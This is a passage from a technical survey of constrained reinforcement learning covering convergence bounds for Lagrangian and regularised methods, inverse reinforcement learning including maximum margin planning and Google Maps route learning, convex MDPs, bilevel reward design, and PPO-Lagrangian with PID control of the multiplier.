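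The nested method makes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ policy updates for each multiplier. Both regularisation weights are of order $\varepsilon$ to keep the bias at that order. The multiplier's step size must also be of order $\varepsilon$, because the slope of the dual function can change at a rate of order $1/\tau$. The error in the multiplier then shrinks by a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2$ per round, so the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Without the quadratic term on the multiplier, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^4$.

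The single-loop method makes one policy update per multiplier update. If the multiplier has barely moved, the previous policy is a good starting point, so the policy can follow its moving target. Each multiplier change adds to the tracking error, and the policy update then multiplies that error by at most $(1+\gamma)/2$, which is 0.995 when $\gamma=0.99$. To keep the total error small, the analysis uses a multiplier step of order $\varepsilon^4$, and the number of updates rises to $1/\varepsilon^5$.

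Starting with an accurate policy reduces the number of updates needed. Close to the target, each policy update makes the error proportional to the square of its previous value. If the algorithm first solves the problem accurately for the initial multiplier, which takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, the policy stays in the region where this holds. The algorithm can then change the multiplier in larger steps, and $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ updates are enough. With $K$ policy updates per multiplier, the exponent is $2+3/2^K$, so two updates per multiplier lower it to 2.75.

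The table compares these bounds with earlier ones for methods that also update the policy and the multiplier in a single loop. It counts exact policy-gradient evaluations and omits logarithmic factors. The last column also omits constants, so it shows only how fast the bounds grow.

| Method | Bound | For $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nested, 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^4$ |
| Single loop after a good start, 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | $10^7$ |
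| Single loop, 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Regularised method of Ding and colleagues, 2023 | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Fixed number of steps per episode, 2024 | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |

The three 2026 results allow several constraints and assume the Slater condition, but they do not require the starting distribution to give every state a positive probability. Many earlier results do, which excludes problems such as a robot that always starts at its charging station. An earlier nested method also reached $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it needed such a starting distribution and a more complicated accelerated update. The comparison lists the same requirement for the $1/\varepsilon^6$ result, although Ding and colleagues write that their method does not need it.

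These are upper bounds on the work required, and an algorithm may converge much faster on a given problem. They also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly, which is rarely possible outside small simulations.

### Learning online with many states

An agent that learns by acting in an unknown environment must explore and estimate its rewards and costs. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extend the regularised method to this case. They track the distance from the current policy and multiplier to the regularised saddle point. With step size $\eta$, regularisation shrinks this distance by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per update. Errors in estimating values and fitting the policy add to the distance, but their effect fades at the same rate.

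In problems with few states, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed for a final policy with error $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Most of the gain comes from the cap on the multiplier. The earlier analysis let the cap grow as $1/\varepsilon$, which forced $\tau$ down to order $\varepsilon^2$. They show that the regularised optimal multiplier stays strictly below a fixed cap based on the slack of a strictly feasible policy. The violation at the regularised optimum is then exactly $\tau$ times the multiplier wherever the multiplier is positive, so $\tau$ can be of order $\varepsilon$.

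The improved bound requires the agent to reuse all its past data. When the agent can represent every policy update exactly, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ if it evaluates each policy with fresh episodes only, and even with reuse the bound grows as the sixteenth power of the episode length. The best known lower bound on the number of episodes is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm or its analysis may leave much room for improvement.

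For problems with many states, Tran and colleagues assume that transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear in known features of each state-action pair. The number of episodes needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. They also cover more general classes of value functions, for which the number of episodes depends on a measure of the class's complexity. They claim the first such guarantee for the final policy that also accounts for exploration.

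The policy has a limited number of parameters, so it can follow the ideal update only approximately. To reduce the error, the algorithm fits the differences between action values in the same state, since adding the same amount to all the values in a state does not change the policy. If an error $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}$ remains, the final policy can still fall short of the optimal reward or violate the constraints by an amount of order $\varepsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$, however long the agent trains. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 could leave a shortfall or violation of 0.1.

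*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* also covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in given features, up to normalisation. The bound of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ still holds, but only if the features can represent the action values to within order $\varepsilon^4$, or about $10^{-8}$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Neither result covers deep neural network policies.

Tran and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial problem that has a known solution and satisfies the theory's assumptions. Over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised version oscillated much less than the same method with $\tau=0$, with both fresh and reused data.

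## Problems in which the reward is the unknown

In dual descent, the reward varies only through the multiplier, which moves the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ along a line. In other problems the whole reward is unknown. An observer may want to infer it from someone's behaviour, or an algorithm may have to invent rewards that make an agent explore. The subgradient rule for the optimal value $V^*(r)$ gives a way to change the reward, and each use requires training one best-response policy. The rule does not help a designer who cares which policy a reward produces, because it describes only how the best return changes.

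### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour. Let $d_E$ be the occupancy measure of a demonstrator, such as a human driver. Under a candidate reward $r$, the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by

$$\Delta(r)=V^*(r)-d_E\cdot r .$$

The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for $r$. It is convex in $r$. If $d$ is the occupancy measure of a best response to $r$, then $d-d_E$ is a subgradient of $\Delta$. A step against this subgradient raises the reward wherever the demonstrator spends more time than the best response, and lowers it wherever the demonstrator spends less.

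The rewards with $\Delta(r)=0$ form the normal cone of $K$ at $d_E$, which Kim and colleagues use to describe the possible explanations. We can compute this cone for the example with three speeds. Suppose the demonstrator has a budget of 2 and follows the constrained optimum, one third fast and two thirds medium, but the observer does not know about the budget. The mixture's return is a weighted average of the rewards for fast and medium. It equals the largest of the three rewards only if

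$$r_{\text{fast}}=r_{\text{medium}}\ge r_{\text{slow}} .$$

The penalised reward at the optimal multiplier, $(14/3,\,14/3,\,0)$, meets this condition. The true reward, $(10,\,6,\,0)$, does not, because under it the demonstrator gets $8/3$ less reward than it would by always going fast. The observer would conclude that the demonstrator is indifferent between fast and medium. A new agent trained on the inferred reward might always go fast, which would use twice the budget.

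An observer who knows the costs and the budget can instead look for a reward and a multiplier together. The penalised rewards of fast and medium must be equal, so $r_{\text{fast}}-r_{\text{medium}}=3\lambda$. The true reward with $\lambda=4/3$ now fits, but so does the reward $(1,1,0)$ with $\lambda=0$.

Kim and colleagues instead allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming a known upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. They scale rewards so that the entries are non-negative and add up to 1. On this scale the true reward is $(0.625,\,0.375,\,0)$, and the demonstrator's shortfall is $1/6$. If the limit is set to $1/6$, the true reward is possible again, but so is $(0.25,\,0.75,\,0)$, which gives medium three times the reward of fast.

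More demonstrators reduce the ambiguity, because a reward must fit all of them. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator strictly narrows the set of possible rewards if its tolerance is below the share of time it spends on previously unvisited state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, the method can find rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The guarantee requires the stated tolerances to be large enough to admit the true reward.

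### Maximum margin planning

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, therefore call IRL ill-posed and describe extra criteria for choosing among rewards. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, require the demonstrator to beat every alternative by a margin, and the margin grows with how much the alternative differs from the demonstration:

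$$d_E\cdot r_\theta\;\ge\;d\cdot r_\theta+d\cdot\ell\qquad\text{for every }d\in K.$$

The loss $\ell(s,a)\ge0$ measures how bad it is to visit a state-action pair that the demonstrator avoids. In route planning, it can be 1 for each map cell that the demonstrator did not visit and 0 elsewhere. The zero reward violates this condition if some policy has a positive loss.

The reward is $r_\theta=\theta\cdot\phi$, a weighted sum of features such as slope and vegetation. Scaling up the weights $\theta$ can widen a margin without changing the behaviour, so the method prefers small weights. Demonstrations may also be inconsistent, so it allows violations of the margin at a price. In its simplest form, with one demonstration, it minimises

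$$\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\max_{d\in K}\,d\cdot(r_\theta+\ell)\;-\;d_E\cdot r_\theta ,$$

where $\rho>0$ sets the preference for small weights. With several demonstrations, each on its own map, the last two terms become an average. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Add $\ell$ to the current reward $r_\theta$ and find an optimal policy for the sum. This policy violates the margin most.
2. Compute its occupancy measure $d$ and subtract $d_E$.
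3. Form the subgradient $g=\rho\theta+\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d_E(s,a)\big)\phi(s,a)$.
4. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta-\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and apply any limits on the weights. For example, the A* path planner needs every move to have a positive cost.

Suppose a demonstrator in the example always goes at medium speed. Each speed has its own weight, $\ell$ is 1 for fast and slow, $\alpha=0.5$, and $\rho=0$.

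| Round | Weights (fast, medium, slow) | Weights plus loss | Planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | fast |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | slow |
| 3 | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | medium |

In the third round the planner reproduces the demonstration even though the loss favours the other speeds, so the subgradient is zero and the weights stop changing. Without the loss, all three speeds would tie in the first round, and a planner that happened to return medium would leave the weights at zero. For $0 < \rho \le 1.5$, the best weights are $(-1/3,\,2/3,\,-1/3)$, which give medium an advantage of exactly 1.

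The same problem can be written as a quadratic programme, but solving that is at least as hard as solving the linear programme of an MDP. The subgradient method needs only a planner, so it can use fast specialised algorithms. Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a small constant step size, the weights approach the optimum at a linear rate until they are within a distance of order $\sqrt{\alpha/\rho}$. With step sizes proportional to $1/t$, the weights converge to the optimum itself, but more slowly. The objective can rise from one step to the next in both cases.

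In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues demonstrated two kinds of route on the same part of a map, one keeping to the roads and the other keeping out of sight. The learned rewards reproduced each preference on another part of the map. The researchers judged this by inspecting the routes, so the experiment shows that the method can learn different goals but not how accurately it learns them.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, tested the value of the margin more directly, but on handwriting recognition rather than planning. They compared the margin method with the perceptron algorithm, which uses the same objective without the loss term. Trained on 600 examples and tested on 5,500, the perceptron overfitted quickly and made noticeably more test errors than the margin method.

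They also considered planners that reach only a fraction $\eta$ of the best score. Such a planner gives an approximate subgradient with error proportional to the best score, $\max_d d\cdot(r_\theta+\ell)$. Their guarantee for learning with approximate subgradients requires the error to be proportional to the whole objective. The objective can be much smaller than the best score because it subtracts the demonstrator's return. They acknowledge that the two results therefore do not combine into a guarantee for approximate planners.

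Maximum margin planning works less well when the demonstrator randomises, because no reward makes a mixture better than both of its parts. If the demonstrator goes fast with probability 1/3 and medium with probability 2/3, and the loss is 1 for slow and 0 for the other two speeds, the method learns the weights $(1/3,\,1/3,\,-2/3)$ for any $\rho$ up to 1. These weights correctly make slow the worst choice, but a planner that uses them will always go fast or always go medium. Osa and colleagues say that the approach works well when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and recommend modelling a distribution over behaviours otherwise.

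### Entropy instead of a margin

An entropy bonus also rules out the zero reward for most demonstrators. Write $V^*_\tau(r)=\max_\pi\{J_r(\pi)+\tau H(\pi)\}$ for the regularised optimal value. The objective becomes

$$\Delta_\tau(\theta)=V^*_\tau(r_\theta)-d_E\cdot r_\theta ,$$

and its gradient is $\sum_{s,a}(d_{\theta,\tau}(s,a)-d_E(s,a))\,\phi(s,a)$, where $d_{\theta,\tau}$ is the occupancy measure of the regularised best response. With a reward of zero, this best response chooses all actions equally often. The gradient there is zero only if the demonstrator has the same average features as an agent acting at random.

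The objective is also the dual function of a constrained problem, that of finding the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average features match the demonstrator's. With one multiplier $\theta_i$ per feature, the Lagrangian is $\tau H(\pi)$ plus $\theta$ times the difference in average features, and maximising it over policies gives $\Delta_\tau(\theta)$. The weights of the inferred reward are therefore multipliers, and they can have either sign because the constraints are equalities.

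Osa and colleagues trace this approach to 2008 work by Ziebart and co-authors. That version maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, including randomness from the environment, so it favoured policies that steered the agent towards unpredictable states. Ziebart's 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, as $H(\pi)$ does.

Suppose the demonstrator in the example is the regularised constrained optimum for $\tau=1$, which goes fast with probability 0.336, medium with 0.656 and slow with 0.008. Its action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, so the rewards are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant. The inferred rewards are about $(3.77,\,4.44,\,0)$, which is the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ at $\lambda=1.557$. An agent trained on them with the same entropy bonus reproduces the demonstrator and has an expected cost of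 2. However, the inferred reward combines the original reward and the cost, so it does not show what the demonstrator would do with a budget of 3.

If the demonstrator never goes slow, no finite reward minimises $\Delta_\tau$, because lowering the reward for slow always improves the fit a little. An upper limit on the size of $\theta$ prevents this.

### How many demonstrations are needed

For problems with a fixed number of steps and a fixed $\tau$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in $\theta$ under the entropy-regularised method decreases as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The excess relative entropy between the demonstrator's runs and those of the learned policy, measured against the best reward in the chosen class, also decreases as $1/n$. Earlier bounds on the corresponding excess loss decreased only as $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, an excess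 of 0.01 would take 100 demonstrations under the new bound and 10,000 under the old one.

The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective $\Delta_\tau$, which depends on the demonstrations only through the demonstrator's average features. With $n$ runs, the error in this average is of order $1/\sqrt n$. This error adds a linear term to the objective, which moves the minimum by an amount of the same order. Near a smooth minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the excess loss is of order $1/n$. This argument requires that the curvature not change too quickly near the minimum, which the proof shows using the entropy bonus.

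Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in $\theta$ so that directions with little effect on behaviour contribute little to it. They assume that the reward is linear with bounded features and that no two values of $\theta$ lead to the same behaviour. The number of demonstrations must also exceed a threshold that increases as the curvature decreases. The demonstrator need not be optimal for any reward in the class, and its runs need not cover every state.

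If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly, no method can improve on the upper bound by more than a logarithmic factor. With $m$ features, every estimator has an error of at least order $\tau m/n$ for some demonstrators. When transitions are random, the upper bound can be larger than this lower bound. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood might reduce the error, but that objective is no longer convex. It is unknown whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute in this case.

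Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions, achieves the same $1/n$ rate for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed number of features, up to normalisation. IRL is therefore more useful when a simple reward explains a complicated policy, and cloning when the policy itself is simple. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments, so the practical benefit of the faster rate remains untested.

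### Learning route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies these methods to a road network with about 200 million states, each of which is a road segment. The demonstrations are trips people took while using navigation. Learning a reward has an advantage over learning a policy here because the system can store one number for each turn in advance and use it for any destination, while a policy would need different actions for every destination.

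Maximum margin planning takes little compute on such a network because each best response is a shortest-path calculation. Entropy-regularised IRL is more robust to noisy demonstrations, but it must compute probabilities over many paths. The paper's method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the stochastic policy for the first $H$ steps from the demonstrated path and the best deterministic path after that. With $H=0$ it becomes a form of maximum margin planning, and with unlimited $H$ it becomes the maximum-entropy method.

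The next table gives the share of routes in a smaller set of cities that each method predicted exactly.

| Method | Reward model | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-designed penalties | linear | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum margin planning | linear | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Maximum entropy | linear | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | sparse linear | 48.5% | 52.3% |
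| Maximum entropy | sparse linear | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Receding horizon | neural network and sparse linear | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Changing the reward model improved accuracy more than switching from maximum margin planning to the maximum-entropy method. For driving, replacing the linear reward model with the sparse linear one raised the accuracy of maximum margin planning by 6.1 percentage points. The maximum-entropy method was more accurate than maximum margin planning by 2.8 points with the linear model and by 0.7 with the sparse one. Worldwide, the receding-horizon method predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, while hand-designed penalties predicted 42.8%.

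When a neural network computes part of the reward, the objective need not be convex, so the guarantees for linear rewards do not apply.

### Convex objectives and Fenchel duality

Some goals are not linear in the occupancy measure, such as exploring the environment evenly or matching a demonstrator's occupancy measure without inferring the reward. Zahavy and colleagues treat such goals as convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function $f(d)$ over $K$. They turn the problem into a game between the agent and an opponent that chooses the agent's rewards.

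The derivation uses the Fenchel conjugate of $f$,

$$f^*(y)=\sup_d\,\{\,y\cdot d-f(d)\,\}.$$

The plane $y\cdot d-f^*(y)$ is the highest plane with slope $y$ that lies nowhere above the graph of $f$. Taking the maximum over all slopes recovers the function,

$$f(d)=\max_y\,\{\,y\cdot d-f^*(y)\,\},$$

provided that $f$ is convex and has no unsuitable jumps at the edge of its domain. Where $f$ is smooth, the maximising slope is the gradient $\nabla f(d)$. Substituting this formula into the original problem gives

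$$\min_{d\in K}f(d)=\min_{d\in K}\max_y\{y\cdot d-f^*(y)\}=\max_y\min_{d\in K}\{y\cdot d-f^*(y)\}.$$

A minimax theorem allows the exchange, since the expression is linear in $d$ and concave in $y$. For a fixed $y$, the agent only has to minimise $y\cdot d$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r=-y$. In terms of this reward,

$$\min_{d\in K}f(d)=\max_r\,\{-V^*(r)-f^*(-r)\}.$$

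Every reward $r$ therefore gives a lower bound on the best value of $f$, just as every multiplier bounds the best constrained reward. The lower bound also holds for non-convex $f$. (Zahavy and colleagues state it with the average policy in place of the best response to $r$, but that value can lie above the optimum before the algorithm has converged.)

The game leads to a simple algorithm that, in each round, trains a best response to the reward $-\nabla f(\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average occupancy measure of all earlier policies. The regret theorem used for dual descent shows that $\bar d$ approaches an optimum if the opponent's choices have low regret. With exact best responses, this is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. The table gives the reward for several goals.

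| Goal | $f(d)$ | Reward in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $-d\cdot r$ | $r$ |
| Apprenticeship learning | $\tfrac12\|d-d_E\|^2$ | $d_E-\bar d$ |
| Exploration | $\sum d\log d$ | $-\log\bar d-1$ |
| CMDP | $-d\cdot r$ within the budget, $\infty$ beyond it | $r-\lambda c$, with an updated $\lambda$ |

In apprenticeship learning, the agent tries to reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Suppose the demonstrator is again one third fast and two thirds medium, and the first policy always goes fast. The next reward is $(-2/3,\,2/3,\,0)$, so the second policy goes medium. The average of the two policies' occupancy measures is half fast and half medium, and the reward $(-1/6,\,1/6,\,0)$ makes the third policy go medium too. The average now equals the demonstrator's measure, so the next reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward,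 which illustrates why no fixed reward can replace some convex objectives.

For exploration, the reward is high for pairs the agent has rarely visited and infinite for those it has never visited. Zahavy and colleagues assume bounded gradients, so their analysis applies here only if the objective is modified, for example by adding a small constant inside the logarithm.

For a CMDP, the conjugate $f^*(-r')$ at a candidate reward $r'$ is

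$$\sup_d\,\{\,d\cdot(r-r')\;:\;d\cdot c\le b\,\}.$$

The supremum is over all vectors $d$, so it is finite only if $r-r'$ is a non-negative multiple of $c$. If $r'=r-\lambda c$ with $\lambda \ge 0$, the supremum is $\lambda b$, and the quantity to minimise is the dual function $D(\lambda)=V^*(r-\lambda c)+\lambda b$. The Lagrangian method is therefore the special case where the opponent can change the reward only through the multiplier. The gradient rule fails when the average exceeds the budget, because the opponent's best multiplier is then infinite. Zahavy and colleagues instead update the multiplier in limited steps, as dual descent does. They also extend the game to convex constraints.

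Apprenticeship learning and IRL also share a game. If $f$ is a distance $\|d-d_E\|$, the opponent picks the reward of bounded size under which the agent does worst compared with the demonstrator. When the opponent moves first, it minimises $V^*(r)-d_E\cdot r$, which is the objective of IRL. The zero reward solves this problem, but this doesn't matter here because the algorithm returns the average policy and discards the rewards.

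Zahavy and colleagues use the same framework to compare two deep-learning methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the agent from the demonstrator and rewards the agent for being hard to distinguish. DIAYN trains a set of skills and rewards each for being easy to distinguish from the rest. Both use the average relative entropy between each policy's occupancy measure and the mean of these measures. GAIL minimises this convex function, while DIAYN maximises it, so the guarantee for convex MDPs covers GAIL's objective but not DIAYN's.

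Small policy updates can reduce the amount of data needed. In the analysis by Zahavy and colleagues, a policy learner with low regret against changing rewards needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$. Training an approximate best response in every round takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$, even when the opponent's regret decreases quickly. Both bounds assume that the opponent knows each policy's true occupancy measure. Estimating it with new runs each time raises the low-regret learner's total to about $1/\varepsilon^3$. They conjecture that reusing old data would restore the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate.

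### Regularised policies and adversarial rewards

An entropy bonus makes a policy robust to certain changes in its reward. For any two policies $\pi$ and $q$, the average of $-\log q(a\mid s)$ over the actions of $\pi$ is at least the entropy of $\pi$, and they are equal when $q=\pi$. Hence

$$J_r(\pi)+\tau H(\pi)=\min_q\,J_{\,r-\tau\log q}(\pi).$$

The left-hand side is the agent's regularised objective. The right-hand side is the agent's lowest return when an opponent can choose any reward of the form $r(s,a)-\tau\log q(a\mid s)$. The opponent must add the bonus $-\tau\log q(a\mid s)$ to every action, and it chooses $q$ to minimise the bonus the agent collects. It cannot make every bonus small at once, because the probabilities $q$ sum to 1 in each state.

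At $\lambda=1.557$ and $\tau=1$, the penalised rewards are $(3.77,\,4.44,\,0)$. The opponent's best choice of $q$ is the regularised policy, and this choice adds about 1.09 to the reward for fast, 0.42 to medium and 4.86 to slow. All three speeds then earn about 4.86, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. An agent that always goes medium is guaranteed only 4.44, because the opponent can make the bonus for medium arbitrarily small.

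Fenchel duality extends this to any convex regulariser $\Omega(d)$:

$$\max_{d\in K}\{d\cdot r-\Omega(d)\}=\max_{d\in K}\min_y\{d\cdot(r-y)+\Omega^*(y)\}.$$

The opponent can subtract any $y$ from the reward but incurs a penalty of $\Omega^*(y)$. If $\Omega(d)=\varepsilon\|d\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean norm, changes with norm at most $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty and larger ones carry an infinite penalty. The agent then has a reason to spread its time over more state-action pairs, because a reward change concentrated on a few pairs would hurt it less.

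However, the robust policy depends on how the opponent can change the reward. If the opponent can lower every entry of the reward independently by up to $\varepsilon$, every policy loses exactly $\varepsilon$ in the worst case, because the entries of $d$ sum to 1. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the robust one, and randomising brings no benefit.

As with the entropy bonus, the right multiplier depends on the regulariser. At $\lambda=4/3$, an agent that guards against changes to the reward that are small in Euclidean norm goes fast half the time and at medium speed the other half, which exceeds the budget.

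### Designing a reward for the policy it produces

A designer usually chooses a reward to obtain a certain behaviour. This is a bilevel problem in which the designer chooses the reward at the upper level and an agent finds a best response to it at the lower level. Suppose the designer in the example chooses $\lambda$, the agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, and the designer wants an expected cost of 2. The designer's loss is the squared difference between the expected cost and 2.

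| Multiplier | Best response | Cost | Designer's loss | Slope of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4/3 | fast | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| between 4/3 and 6 | medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| above 6 | slow | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The slope of the dual function shows which way to move the multiplier, but the designer's loss has a slope of zero everywhere except at the two jumps. The loss depends entirely on how the policy changes, and the subgradient rule leaves that change out.

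The answer also depends on how the agent breaks ties. At $\lambda=4/3$, the loss is 0 if the agent chooses the best mixture for the designer, going fast a third of the time, but 4 if it always goes fast. A designer who has to allow for the worst choice should use a multiplier strictly between $4/3$ and 6, which gives a loss of 1.

With entropy regularisation, the best response changes smoothly, so the designer's loss has a slope. At $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=1$, this slope is about −4.2, so the designer should raise the multiplier. With $\tau=0.1$, the slope at the same point is only about −0.016, because almost all the change happens near $\lambda=4/3$. In larger problems, computing the slope requires differentiating the whole best response with respect to the reward, which means solving a large system of equations.

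Penalty-based bilevel methods avoid that derivative. They choose the reward parameters $x$ and a policy $\pi$ together, and penalise the policy for falling short of the best return under its own reward. If $F(x,\pi)$ is the designer's loss, they minimise

$$F(x,\pi)+\sigma\,\big(V^*(r_x)-J_{r_x}(\pi)\big),$$

where $\sigma>0$ is the weight of the penalty. The term in brackets is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a best response. It is the same shortfall as in IRL, with the designer's candidate policy in place of the demonstrator. The subgradient rule applies to it because it contains the optimal value $V^*$, and $\pi$ is now a separate variable that stays fixed while we differentiate with respect to $x$. If $d$ is the occupancy measure of a best response, the gradient for the reward parameters is

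$$\nabla_xF+\sigma\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\big)\nabla_xr_x(s,a).$$

Each round of the method trains a best response to the current reward, improves $\pi$ on the combined objective, and then moves $x$ against this gradient.

In the example, the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\sigma=1$. The candidate policy that minimises the combined objective goes fast with probability $5/9$ and medium otherwise. Its cost is $8/3$, while the best response has a cost of 4. The gradient with respect to $\lambda$ is the difference, $8/3-4=-4/3$, so $\lambda$ rises. When $\lambda=4/3$ and the policy goes fast with probability $1/3$, both the designer's loss and the penalty are zero.

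The penalty weight $\sigma$ is hard to choose. With $\sigma=6$ and $\lambda=0$, the penalty is so strong that the best candidate policy always goes fast. This policy equals the best response, so the gradient for $\lambda$ is zero and the method makes no progress. The same happens for every $\lambda$ up to $2/3$. If $\sigma$ is too small, the final policy may not be a best response, so an agent trained on the designed reward would behave differently. A common compromise is to start with a small weight and increase it gradually. The combined objective is generally not jointly convex in the reward and the policy, so the method may still stop at a local minimum.

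Even a perfect solution may not be enough if the designer passes on only the reward, because another agent may choose a different optimal policy. The designer must either pass on the policy too or include an entropy bonus in the agent's objective.

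## Lagrangian methods in deep reinforcement learning

Robots and vehicles have continuous states and actions, so practitioners use a neural network as the policy and estimate its reward and cost from sampled episodes. The most common constrained method in this setting is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines primal-dual updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. During training the cost can swing far above and below the budget, and many researchers have looked for better ways to adjust the multiplier since 2020.

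Most experiments use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Simulated robots either reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, or run under a speed limit. The budget usually limits the total cost of an episode, typically to 25.

### PPO-Lagrangian

The method trains a policy network and two critics, one that predicts future reward and one that predicts future cost. From the critics and the recorded data, it estimates each action's advantage twice, as $A_r$ for the reward and as $A_c$ for the cost. Advantages are linear in the reward, so the advantage under the penalised reward is

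$$A_\lambda = A_r-\lambda A_c .$$

A single critic for the penalised reward would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed, which is why there are two. Each training epoch has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate $A_r$ and $A_c$ for the recorded actions.
3. Compute the mean cost per episode, $\hat J_c$, and use it to update $\lambda$ as in dual descent.
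4. Improve the policy with several gradient steps, and fit the critics to the new data.

In the last step, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(wA_\lambda,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_\lambda\big),$$

where $w$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% brings no further gain. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the penalised advantage in this formula. The software library OmniSafe does it slightly differently. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the code clips only the reward part, subtracts the cost part unclipped, and divides the total by $1+\lambda$. The division keeps a large multiplier from producing very large policy steps, and it does not change which policy is best.

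Implementations also differ in how they update the multiplier. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its typical recent size, and sets no upper limit on $\lambda$. Suppose the learning rate is 0.035 and the first epoch exceeds the budget by 50. A plain gradient step would raise the multiplier by 1.75, but Adam raises it by 0.035, whatever the size of the excess. The multiplier is then no longer a running total of the excess cost, the property that made the average cost meet the budget in dual descent.

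According to OmniSafe, results depend on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may exceed the budget.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

A few noisy gradient steps do not give a best response to the current multiplier, and the resulting policy's distance from one is unknown. The measured constraint violation therefore only approximates a subgradient of the dual function, with unknown error. The policy can also stop at a local optimum. Practitioners keep a single network from the end of training. Guarantees for averaged iterates do not cover this network, and last-iterate proofs do not extend to deep networks.

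The policy and multiplier updates also discount costs differently. The critics typically use a discount factor of 0.99, so a cost 100 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.37 in the policy update. The multiplier update uses the undiscounted sum of an episode's costs. The two updates therefore correspond to slightly different constrained problems.

### Overshoot, oscillation and over-caution

In a typical failure, the multiplier starts small, and the agent learns to earn reward in ways that push its cost over the budget. The multiplier then rises for as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too strong, so the cost keeps falling and the reward falls with it. In the training curves, the multiplier peaks after the cost does, and the reward dips after each multiplier peak.

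The over-cautious phase can last much longer than the violation that caused it. Costs are never negative, so an agent with a budget of 25 can be at most 25 below it. With plain gradient steps, ten epochs at a cost of 100, which is 75 over budget, raise the multiplier by an amount that takes at least 30 epochs to remove. If the agent learns to stand still during this phase, it also collects no data on how to do the task safely.

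### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as the output of a controller, like the heating power that a thermostat sets. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds three terms. If $e_k=\hat J_c-b$ is the overspending in epoch $k$, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

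The integral $I_k$ is the running total of the cost minus the budget, which the algorithm resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With this term alone, the method is ordinary dual descent with learning rate $K_I$. The proportional term responds to the current excess over the budget and vanishes once the cost returns to the budget, so it doesn't prolong the penalty. The derivative term $\partial_k$ is the increase in cost since an earlier epoch, or zero if the cost has fallen. It can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the budget.

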